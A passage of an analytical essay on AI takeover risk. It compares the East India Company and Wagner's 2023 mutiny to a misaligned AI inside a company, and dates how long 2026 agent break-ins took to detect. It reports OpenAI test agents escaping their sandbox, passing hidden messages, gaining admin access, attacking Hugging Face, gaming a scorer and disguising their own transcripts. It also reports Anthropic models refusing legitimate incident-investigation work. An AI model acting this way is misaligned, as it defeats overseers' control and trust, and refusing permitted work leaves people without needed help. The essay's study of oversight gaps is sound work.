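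Parliament intervened after the Company ran out of money. During a banking crisis in 1772, the directors secretly told the government that they needed at least £1 million. According to World History Encyclopedia, this need for a loan gave the government its leverage. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* reports that the prime minister, Lord North, thought the Crown would govern the Company's territory better than its directors did. Yet the Regulating Act of 1773 left the Company in charge, under new rules and a governor-general.

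The India Act of 1784 went further by setting up a Board of Control, through which ministers could supervise the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended the Company's trading business in 1833 but let it keep governing. Parliament did not replace the Company with direct British rule until 1858, after a huge rebellion in northern India.

By 1765, the Company was entrenched in Bengal, where no local ruler could remove it. Britain always could, and could have acted decades earlier than it did if it had been willing to accept the consequences. Company rule ended a century after Plassey, when the British Crown took over, so Bengal remained under foreign rule.

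### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Wagner Group was a private military company run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had been close to President Vladimir Putin. It fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. By June 2023, Prigozhin had been publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the army's chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, of incompetence and treason for months. On 10 June, the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have taken away much of Prigozhin's independence. He refused, and Putin sided with the ministry.

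The times below are in Moscow time and come mainly from Pir-Budagyan (2023), in *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June, 9:25 pm | Prigozhin announces that Wagner will punish the military leadership and destroy anyone who resists |
| Later that evening | The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, opens a criminal case against him for calling for an armed rebellion |
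| 24 June, 2:03 am | Prigozhin says his forces have crossed from Ukraine into Russia |
| 2:13 am | The defence ministry publishes a video in which General Sergei Surovikin asks the fighters to stop |
| 5:15 am | Pictures show armed men and tanks around the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don |
| 7:42 am | Prigozhin publishes a video in which he claims to hold the city's military sites |
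| 9:04 am | The ministry offers the fighters security guarantees if they go back |
| 10:00 am | Putin promises on television to punish the mutineers |
| 11:48 am | The Chechen leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, says his units are on their way; they never reach the centre of Rostov |
| 2:36 pm | A news outlet reports Wagner vehicles about 360 km south of Moscow |
| 7:25 pm | Prigozhin says his columns are turning back |
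| 11:00 pm | Wagner leaves Rostov |

The sources differ on some of the timing. BBC's *Wagner chief's 24 hours of chaos in Russia* puts the criminal case after the capture of Rostov, while South China Morning Post's *How Russia's mercenary revolt unfolded* dates it to Friday 23 June. The Irish Times' *Timeline* (2023) puts the halt at 8:30 pm, about an hour later than Pir-Budagyan does.

The authorities also put Moscow and the surrounding region under counter-terrorism rules. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Wagner withdraws from Moscow, Prigozhin leaves for Belarus after striking deal* (2023) places the formal announcement after Prigozhin said he held the Rostov headquarters and before Putin's speech. The BBC reports the same measures in Voronezh, a city on the road north. Wagner still met hardly any resistance on the ground, according to Meduza's *Prigozhin's rebellion* (2023), and shot down several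 helicopters and a military aeroplane. Prigozhin said his men came within 200 km of Moscow. Some may have got as far as Kolomna, about 120 km from the city.

Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, negotiated the halt by telephone. By his own account, he told Prigozhin that nobody would hand over Shoigu and Gerasimov and that Putin would not meet him. Prigozhin eventually dropped both demands and agreed to move to Belarus. The FSB closed its case on 27 June, four days after opening it. Putin let the fighters choose between army contracts, going home and leaving for Belarus, and on 29 June he met Prigozhin and Wagner's commanders after all. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August.

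### How it got so far and why it stopped

The Russian state had paid for most of the Wagner force that marched against it. Putin said afterwards that the government had given Wagner about 86 billion roubles for wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. The company had tanks, combat experience and a base of operations next to the Russian border. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, though other estimates are as low as 8,000.

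Russia also had some warning. The commander of the National Guard, Viktor Zolotov, said that people around Prigozhin had leaked plans for a rebellion between 22 and 25 June, although he had a reason to claim he wasn't surprised. American officials heard about the plans by 21 June but kept quiet because they feared Putin would accuse them of organising a coup. Lukashenko admitted he and Putin had thought the quarrel would go away on its own.

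Once the march began, the FSB had legal authority to act within a few hours at most, but opening a criminal case did not stop Wagner's advance. The CIA's director, William Burns, said that Russia's security services, army and leaders "appeared to be adrift" for much of the 36 hours. Officers may have been unsure which side to take, since Prigozhin was attacking the defence minister while claiming to be loyal to Russia. Anthropic had itself switched off Fable 5, but the Russian government needed force to stop Wagner, and the units that might have used it were slow, absent or unwilling.

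It is less clear why Prigozhin stopped. A senior US official told ABC News that it was a mystery, since he seemed to be in a dominant position (Good Morning America's *Russian rebellion timeline*). He may have stopped partly because his plan had already gone wrong. Western officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had meant to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov during their visit to the south, but the FSB found out two days beforehand and he had to start early. No large army unit joined him. British security sources said that Russian intelligence had threatened the families of Wagner's leaders.

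Prigozhin might have reached the outskirts of Moscow, but he would then have needed officials, soldiers and police to obey him. Putin still had something to offer all of them, including Prigozhin's own men.

### Force and benefit

Unlike Anthropic or Microsoft, these companies already had soldiers, so an attempt to restrain them could start a war. Siraj-ud-Daula's capture of Calcutta brought Clive to Bengal, Mir Kasim's customs reform led to the Battle of Buxar, and the order to sign contracts pushed Prigozhin towards mutiny. A government that faces an armed company may do better to disarm it before trying other restraints, or to leave it alone until it can be disarmed. Mild measures that warn the company could be the worst choice.

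Whether the state benefits from the company's growth also matters. Britain received money from the East India Company and had little reason to fear its army, so it took decades to impose real control. Russia armed Wagner while it was useful in Ukraine, and tried to bring it under the defence ministry only once Prigozhin had become a nuisance. In both cases, the benefits came early and made the company harder to restrain later.

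An AI developer today has no army, and governments have reasons to want it to grow. Some help it build data centres. Its position is therefore closest to the East India Company's in relation to Britain. But the Company could not have conquered Britain while Parliament hesitated, whereas a misaligned AI might use a similar delay to make itself impossible to remove. The developer's position could also move closer to Wagner's if the armed forces came to depend on its systems, or if its AI could break into military computers. The government might then have supplied the force used against it.

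### Arguing from history to AI

Writers on AI risk use both companies as warnings. They cite the East India Company to show how a trader with narrow commercial aims can end up governing a country, and they list Wagner with Rome's Praetorian Guard and Egypt's Mamluks as hired soldiers who turned on their employers. They argue that such takeovers follow a pattern in which a weaker party lets a more capable one inside its defences and trusts contracts to restrain it. A superintelligent AI would be more capable than any of these groups, so they expect it to have an even greater advantage.

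This argument relies on selectively chosen examples. A list of betrayals leaves out the mercenaries who took their pay and went home, so it can't show how common betrayal is. In Bengal, the French and Dutch had armed companies as well as the English. The French company lost its base there in 1757 and was out of business by 1769. The Dutch company sent a fleet in 1759, failed, and had to promise never to bring troops to Bengal again. The English East India Company had itself failed in the 1680s. Plassey shows that a company can displace a government, and Wagner shows that one can march most of the way to a capital in a day, but these cases don't show how often companies that try will succeed.

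People also ran both companies, and governments could exploit their divided loyalties. East India Company officials enriched themselves at its expense, and Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, complained that it paid 30% to 50% too much for its goods. This corruption helped to bankrupt the Company, which allowed Parliament to intervene. Prigozhin's people leaked his plans, and his commanders had families to worry about. Copies of one AI with a shared goal might not steal from one another or talk to the security services, and a government couldn't offer them exile, as Prigozhin was offered in Belarus. A captured company's human employees would still have these weaknesses, so a government might do better to focus on them than on the AI.

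Human speed also limited both companies. Clive waited months for letters from London, and Prigozhin's column could go no faster than its lorries. An AI could plan and communicate far more quickly, but it could not get a column to Moscow any faster. It would probably also find it harder than Clive did to put an ally on a throne, because Clive had Mir Jafar, a well-known general with supporters at court.

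## How long it took to detect AI agents' break-ins in 2026

Prigozhin publicly announced his mutiny, so the Russian government knew about it almost at once. A misaligned AI inside a company would have no reason to announce its plans. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it might go unnoticed. In each, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out long computer tasks on its own) got into an organisation's systems without its permission. No investigator has found that any of these agents wanted lasting power, but an agent that did could have used the same delays in detection.

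The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that OpenAI was testing were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its models were responsible.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI can find and use weaknesses in software. To see what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that staff had several warnings before the attack.

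In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time, more than six weeks before the breach.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and it ran until 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI then took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and built a replacement. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages meant, and cyber tests resumed on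 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

The monitoring tool worked fairly well in June, raising the alarm after only a day. The people who received the alarm treated it as a side effect of a hacking test, which was a reasonable guess because agents in such a test are supposed to hack. A captured company could have the same problem with an AI that runs procurement or security, where unusual purchases or access requests are part of the job.

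OpenAI had also monitored its employees' AI coding tools much more closely than its research tests. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters reports that nobody monitored the test system by default and that employees struggled to keep up with data from many simultaneous tests. OpenAI told Reuters that the reports contained several inaccuracies but gave no examples.

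The May events and the July attack are less closely linked than their dates suggest. Some of the May activity took place on Hugging Face's own website, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it was connected to the later breach. However, the model behind most of the attack could have learned from the earlier agents, whose messages were still readable when its training began. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the start of that training to 11 June.

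### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing on other people's computers, and the last was at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access. The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, and nearly half of the actions fell on Saturday 11 July.

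According to OpenAI's table of events, internal information first leaked from Hugging Face at 04:38 that Saturday, and the agents ran their first command on its servers at 16:07. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands in one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that a skilled human hacker would have needed weeks to do what the models did in a few hours.

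It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the 11th. Either way, Hugging Face removed the agents within two and a half days of the first leak.

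Hugging Face could have detected the attack sooner. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or marked them as urgent. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, so the attack's weekend timing probably slowed detection.

The company then needed to work out what the agents had done. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains that it used AI to analyse the logs in hours rather than days, but first lost some time because Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. The models' safeguards could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A government's investigators could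 face the same refusals, and would have even more reason to avoid a commercial model if they suspected the company that made it.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and knew that an AI agent system had carried it out. It did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI still did not know that its own models were involved.

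At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, responders found passwords and access keys for Hugging Face among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

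This was nine days after the breach began and four days after Hugging Face published its account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, which The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* puts at five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

OpenAI was partly lucky, because the alert on 19 July was about later activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there might have been no alert and no reason to call Hugging Face about the keys. A captured company might never make that call, or the AI might find the files first and delete them.

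But Hugging Face's own investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, along with the outside account the agents had used for storage. They could probably have traced the attack to OpenAI without its help, although they had not done so by the time OpenAI called. For a takeover through a company, being able to trace an attack this way matters more than OpenAI's call, because it doesn't depend on the company being honest.

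### Stopping the models

OpenAI began to stop the tests at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had detected them. One agent had also solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also cut the research environment's access to the outside world. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down everything that used the same family of internal models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that it had just identified.

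OpenAI took ten days after the alert to shut down the last known version, even though it owned the computers, knew the model and wanted to stop it. Officers entering a captured company with a court order would start out knowing much less.

The longer pauses came later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

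On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, announced that it was pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents probed US government websites. If the Press Trust of India is right, the public announcement came within five days of the unauthorised act, whereas similar acts in the spring had led only to an internal alert.

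OpenAI also aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. A pause would then come about an hour after detection, whereas 23 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery of 20 July. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI already knew how the attack had unfolded when it made that judgment.

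### What outside investigators checked

OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

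The agents were trying to trick the scoring program, and many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

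Some agents also worked on altering the records of their own behaviour. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators assessed, an agent had disguised what it was doing. The agents did this on a small scale, to fool a scoring program rather than the security staff. Even so, anyone using such transcripts to monitor the agents would have been relying on a partly false record. An AI with more to hide could use the same ability to stay undetected for longer.

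The investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the missed warnings of June and July are known mainly from OpenAI's own account, but OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to review the transcripts, and the data lacked a small part of the agents' activity.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also corrected the campaign's reported length after publishing its detailed timeline, and on 30 July it corrected its description of who had set up an outside system that the agents used.

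### Break-ins that took months to come out

Hugging Face was unusual among the victims because it noticed the attack without being told. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Whichever day in August OpenAI found out, it took longer to recognise the access than to report it. If it found out on the 1st, the access had gone unrecognised for 44 days, and OpenAI then waited 40 days to tell the government. If it found out on the 31st, the figures are 74 and 10. A reporting delay of up to 40 days would still be serious. For the government, the days before OpenAI reported it are also part of the hidden phase, because only people inside the company knew.

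Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. The earliest of these break-ins took 13 to 17 weeks to become public. A test of Google's Gemini in May led to another break-in, which was confirmed only in September.

Human mistakes explain part of this. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) describes how Irregular, a firm that builds fake networks for hacking tests, left some of them connected to the real internet while testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An agent told to attack a fake company could then reach a real one, so such a case is weak evidence of misalignment. It is still good evidence about detection, because nobody running the test noticed the agent leave the fake network.

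A later case shows that tracing a break-in can depend on someone admitting to it. On 25 October, an AI hacking tool called ARTEX got into the sales and support systems of WorkOS, an American technology company. An employee noticed an unusual load on the system five days later, after the tool had finished downloading customer data in bulk. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a security researcher then came forward and admitted that the tool had escaped from a test. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed this using the researcher's technical evidence.

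The table gives the main dates. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Break-in | First noticed | Victim or government told who was responsible | Public disclosure | First official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 11–13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July | California investigation, September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by OpenAI | 10 September | – | Hearing, 6 October |
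| Anthropic's tests | From April | – | – | 30 July | US federal inquiry, reported 30 September |
| Gemini test | May | – | – | Confirmed in September | – |
| WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October, by WorkOS | After the researcher came forward | By November | – |

These delays are probably shorter than the typical one, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has found. Suppose agents broke into ten companies in June, and by December six had noticed, after an average of 40 days. The other four would have gone at least five months without noticing, but the 40-day average would not include them.

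The companies also know of many cases that the public does not. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes California's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state's complaint lists the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the places the agents reached, and Inc. Russia (2026) reports that most of the cases had not previously been public.

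In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026).

### The official inquiries

Law enforcement knew by 16 July that an AI had attacked Hugging Face, but not which AI. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had brought in the FBI before it and OpenAI shared information. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, so it isn't clear whether the bureau was close to finding the source. The AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress within days of OpenAI's announcement, but a bill couldn't help with an incident already under way.

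California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. On 1 October, he announced a subpoena for more details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The day before, news had come out that the Federal Trade Commission was conducting an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so it may not have been a response to the attack.

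The European Union's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by 17 October, although lawyers disputed whether the EU's AI Act covered the incidents, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, and asked the court to order it to stop. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had allegedly entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). She did not name the banks.

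The Hugging Face case can now be divided into stages.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First internal observation to OpenAI recognising its role | 26 May – 20 July | 55 days |
| First leak to Hugging Face ending the attack | 11 – 13 July | 2.4 days |
| End of the attack to Hugging Face's disclosure | 13 – 16 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI recognising its role | 16 – 20 July | 4 days |
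| OpenAI's alert to the first shutdown | 19 July | 5.5 hours |
| OpenAI's alert to the shutdown of the last known version | 19 – 29 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI's announcement to California's investigation | 21 July – September | 6 to 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's announcement to California's lawsuit | 21 July – 16 November | 118 days |

The longest stage by far is the wait for a government to ask a court to intervene. But the officials did not face an emergency, because OpenAI had already shut down the models. The US government took about a day to issue its order against Fable 5, so the 118 days are weak evidence of how fast it would act against a company that refused to stop. The 55 days are more worrying, because they passed inside a company that employed many security experts and was testing its models for exactly this ability.

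### What the delays mean for a takeover

To apply the formula for the race between the AI and the government, suppose a misaligned AI had taken its first hostile step on 26 May and needed 60 days to entrench itself. The first usable sign for an outsider would have come 55 days later, on 20 July, leaving a government five days to decide, obtain authority and carry out a shutdown. If the AI had started on 8 July and needed ten days, it would have finished before anyone outside OpenAI knew where it was.

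This supports the fast view of how long the hidden phase could last. The speed of the attack also supports it, since a government could not have done much in the 13 hours the agents needed to gain control of several clusters. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", a personal view she gives in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

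The incidents are much weaker evidence of how soon an AI could entrench itself. The agents gained control of servers, which their owners could wipe or disconnect, and lost most of that control within days. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing who they were. Nobody has shown that they could have survived a determined effort to remove them, let alone controlled a company's money or staff. They also held back in some respects. One of Hugging Face's engineers told Forlini that whenever the agent used a destructive cloud command, it ran the command only as a simulation.

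The agents' activity was conspicuous, which also gives the slow view some support. They overloaded OpenAI's software service in July, and an unusual load revealed the tool at WorkOS. But these agents were hurrying to finish a test, and a misaligned AI could choose to work slowly. If it spread 17,600 actions over a year, it would take about two actions an hour, which might not stand out from the other activity on a large company's computers.

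OpenAI's cooperation is the biggest difference between these incidents and a takeover through a company. Once its staff understood what had happened, they stopped the tests, told the victim and published an account within about two days. They were not deceived about the models' role for long, and no AI was advising them on whether to disclose it. At a captured company, the people reading the alerts might rely on the misaligned AI to tell them which mattered. OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June even without such an adviser.

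## What outsiders can see of a company's preparations

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked on computers that already existed, so a passer-by would have noticed nothing. Adding computers is harder to hide. A large data centre can draw as much electricity as a city, takes months to build and usually needs several permits. People who hold the slow view expect such preparations to give a government ample warning. The buildings do appear early, but the warning only helps if officials understand what they are for and want to stop them. An AI inside a company could also do a great deal without any new buildings.

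### Measuring a data centre from the air

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and then look for three features that warehouses lack. The first is cooling equipment, most of which stands outside the building or on its roof because AI chips give off so much heat. The others are rows of diesel backup generators and, usually, a nearby substation.

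Free satellite images show cleared land and new roofs. They arrive about every three days, according to Epoch AI, though clouds can hide the ground. The analysts use sharper images to count the cooling units and their fans, and then calculate

IT power = (cooling capacity of one unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, their first estimate was 1,500 MW, far too high for a building of that size, because they had applied their cooling-tower formula to a different kind of equipment. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its IT power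 estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. If the estimates were off by a factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 could have anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW, so the order of the three is uncertain. But the estimates are precise enough for a government to notice that a company is building on a huge scale.

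The bigger gap is the computing capacity that Epoch AI's database misses. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are in the United States, and sites under 100 MW are harder to find.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) shows how much notice an observer could get. Land clearing began on 28 February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by 19 October, 233 days later, and 946 MW by 15 June 2026, after 472 days. Anyone who recognised what the land was being cleared for would have had almost eight months' notice before the first large group of chips came online.

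A company that uses an existing building can shorten the construction period visible to outsiders. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts its power at about 300 MW. The data centre occupies a former Electrolux factory, according to the investment firm BOND. Satellite images would have shown no new factory-sized roof, only the equipment that workers added outside.

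### Applications, purchases and company filings

A data centre that needs grid power has to apply for a connection, often years ahead. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, planned to study its first large group of applicants together and publish a transmission plan in autumn 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside this process. This is a serious exception because Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposed AI campuses would have their own off-grid power plants.

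Chip purchases are less visible. No general US law requires companies to report the chips they buy for use in the country, so Epoch AI often has to infer which chips a site contains from sales data. It assumes that chips take about three months to go into service. The first group of processors at Colossus 2 had been running for months before SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, disclosed that there were about 110,000 of them. The figure appeared in the registration document for SpaceX's share sale, which SAN dates to June 2026.

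Mergers and changes in ownership have fixed deadlines under American law:

| Event | Who learns of it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Large merger or takeover | Federal competition authorities, in confidence | Before completion, usually followed by a 30-day wait |
| Purchase of more than 5% of a listed company's shares by somebody who may seek influence | The public | 5 business days |
| Change of control or departure of the chief executive at a listed company | The public | 4 business days |
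| Serious cyberattack on a listed company | The public | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material |
| Results of a large listed company | The public | 40 days after a quarter, 60 days after the year |

Competition authorities would therefore hear at least a month in advance if a captured company made a large bid for a robot manufacturer. If it bought only the manufacturer's robots, it would not normally have to notify them, because ordinary purchases of goods are exempt. The other deadlines in the table apply mainly to companies with publicly traded shares. Banks and suppliers may know more than these filings reveal, but they have little reason to report an ordinary customer who pays on time.

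### The turbines at Southaven

xAI's power plants show how little may happen after everyone has seen what a company is doing. At Colossus 1, the company ran as many as 35 gas turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said lacked permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* recounts. For Colossus 2, it put turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Epoch AI suggests that it may have done this to get faster approval.

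The dates below come mainly from The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* (2026).

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Official or legal step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | None of the disputed turbines yet | Mississippi's environmental regulator describes the planned turbines as mobile and temporary |
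| August–December 2025 | 27 installed | – |
| 14 April 2026 | At least 27 | NAACP sues under the Clean Air Act |
| May 2026 | 57 by mid-month | NAACP asks for a preliminary injunction |
| 15 June 2026 | – | US Justice Department asks to join the case and have it dismissed |
| 19 October 2026 | 69 | Judge Debra Brown lets the department join but refuses to dismiss the case |
| 30 October 2026 | 69 | Brown rules that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and rejects xAI's own request for dismissal |

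Everyone knew about the turbines. The regulator had told the company it needed no air permits because each turbine would stay on a trailer. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite position in January 2026. The plaintiffs sued more than eight months after the first installations, and the company then added turbines faster than the court could consider them. The 30 October ruling came 455 days after installation began, and Judge Brown had still not decided whether to grant the injunction.

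Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes the Justice Department calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". A Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley, declared that xAI's Grok was one of only four frontier models able to support national security work across classified networks. He said it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the campaign against Iran. Mississippi's governor also asked the court to protect the company. Judge Brown ruled that the government could not end a lawsuit that Congress had allowed citizens to bring, and she did not consider the government's security concerns relevant to that question.

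Several takeover arguments rely on this kind of dependence, and xAI benefited from it without threatening anyone. The government's lawyers went to court to keep the power on because the Pentagon used xAI's product. They were arguing about air pollution, though, and might take a different view if shown that Grok was misaligned. Under the ruling, private citizens can also continue such a case when officials side with the company, but lawsuits are slow.

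The company may never have to switch the turbines off early. According to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026), it plans to remove all 69 by July 2027 as it moves to a permanent plant, which received a permit in March 2026. Mississippi normally lets temporary turbines run for 12 months, but it has given some of these five extra months because the permanent turbines are late.

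In another case at Southaven, the regulator didn't notice the work. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that officials learned at a July 2026 meeting that the company had begun building on about 30 acres without the permits that control muddy run-off. Work at one of the properties seemed to have started around the beginning of the year. Thirty acres covers about 1,200 pixels in the free satellite images that Epoch AI uses, so anyone who looked could probably have seen the evidence.

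Inspectors visited the day after the meeting, and the agency sent violation notices on 10 August. The public learned of them from a securities filing on 22 October, 73 days later. The company told investors the fines could reach $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to invest in Southaven. A company in a hurry could treat a fine of that size as a minor cost.

### Texas and the local votes

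Texas shows that a government can also act quickly on what it sees. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's electricity regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit data centres that wanted to join the grid, and to connect no new ones until the audit was finished. ERCOT suspended its study of the first group the same day. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres.

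Before Abbott's order, the state regulator sent 377 firms a survey about their power and water use, and 28 replied, Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Under the order, a project that withheld this information would get no connection. Applicants also had to describe their financing, ownership and "controlling interests". The question about controlling interests comes closest to asking who really runs a company, but a company controlled by an AI could answer it truthfully by listing its human owners.

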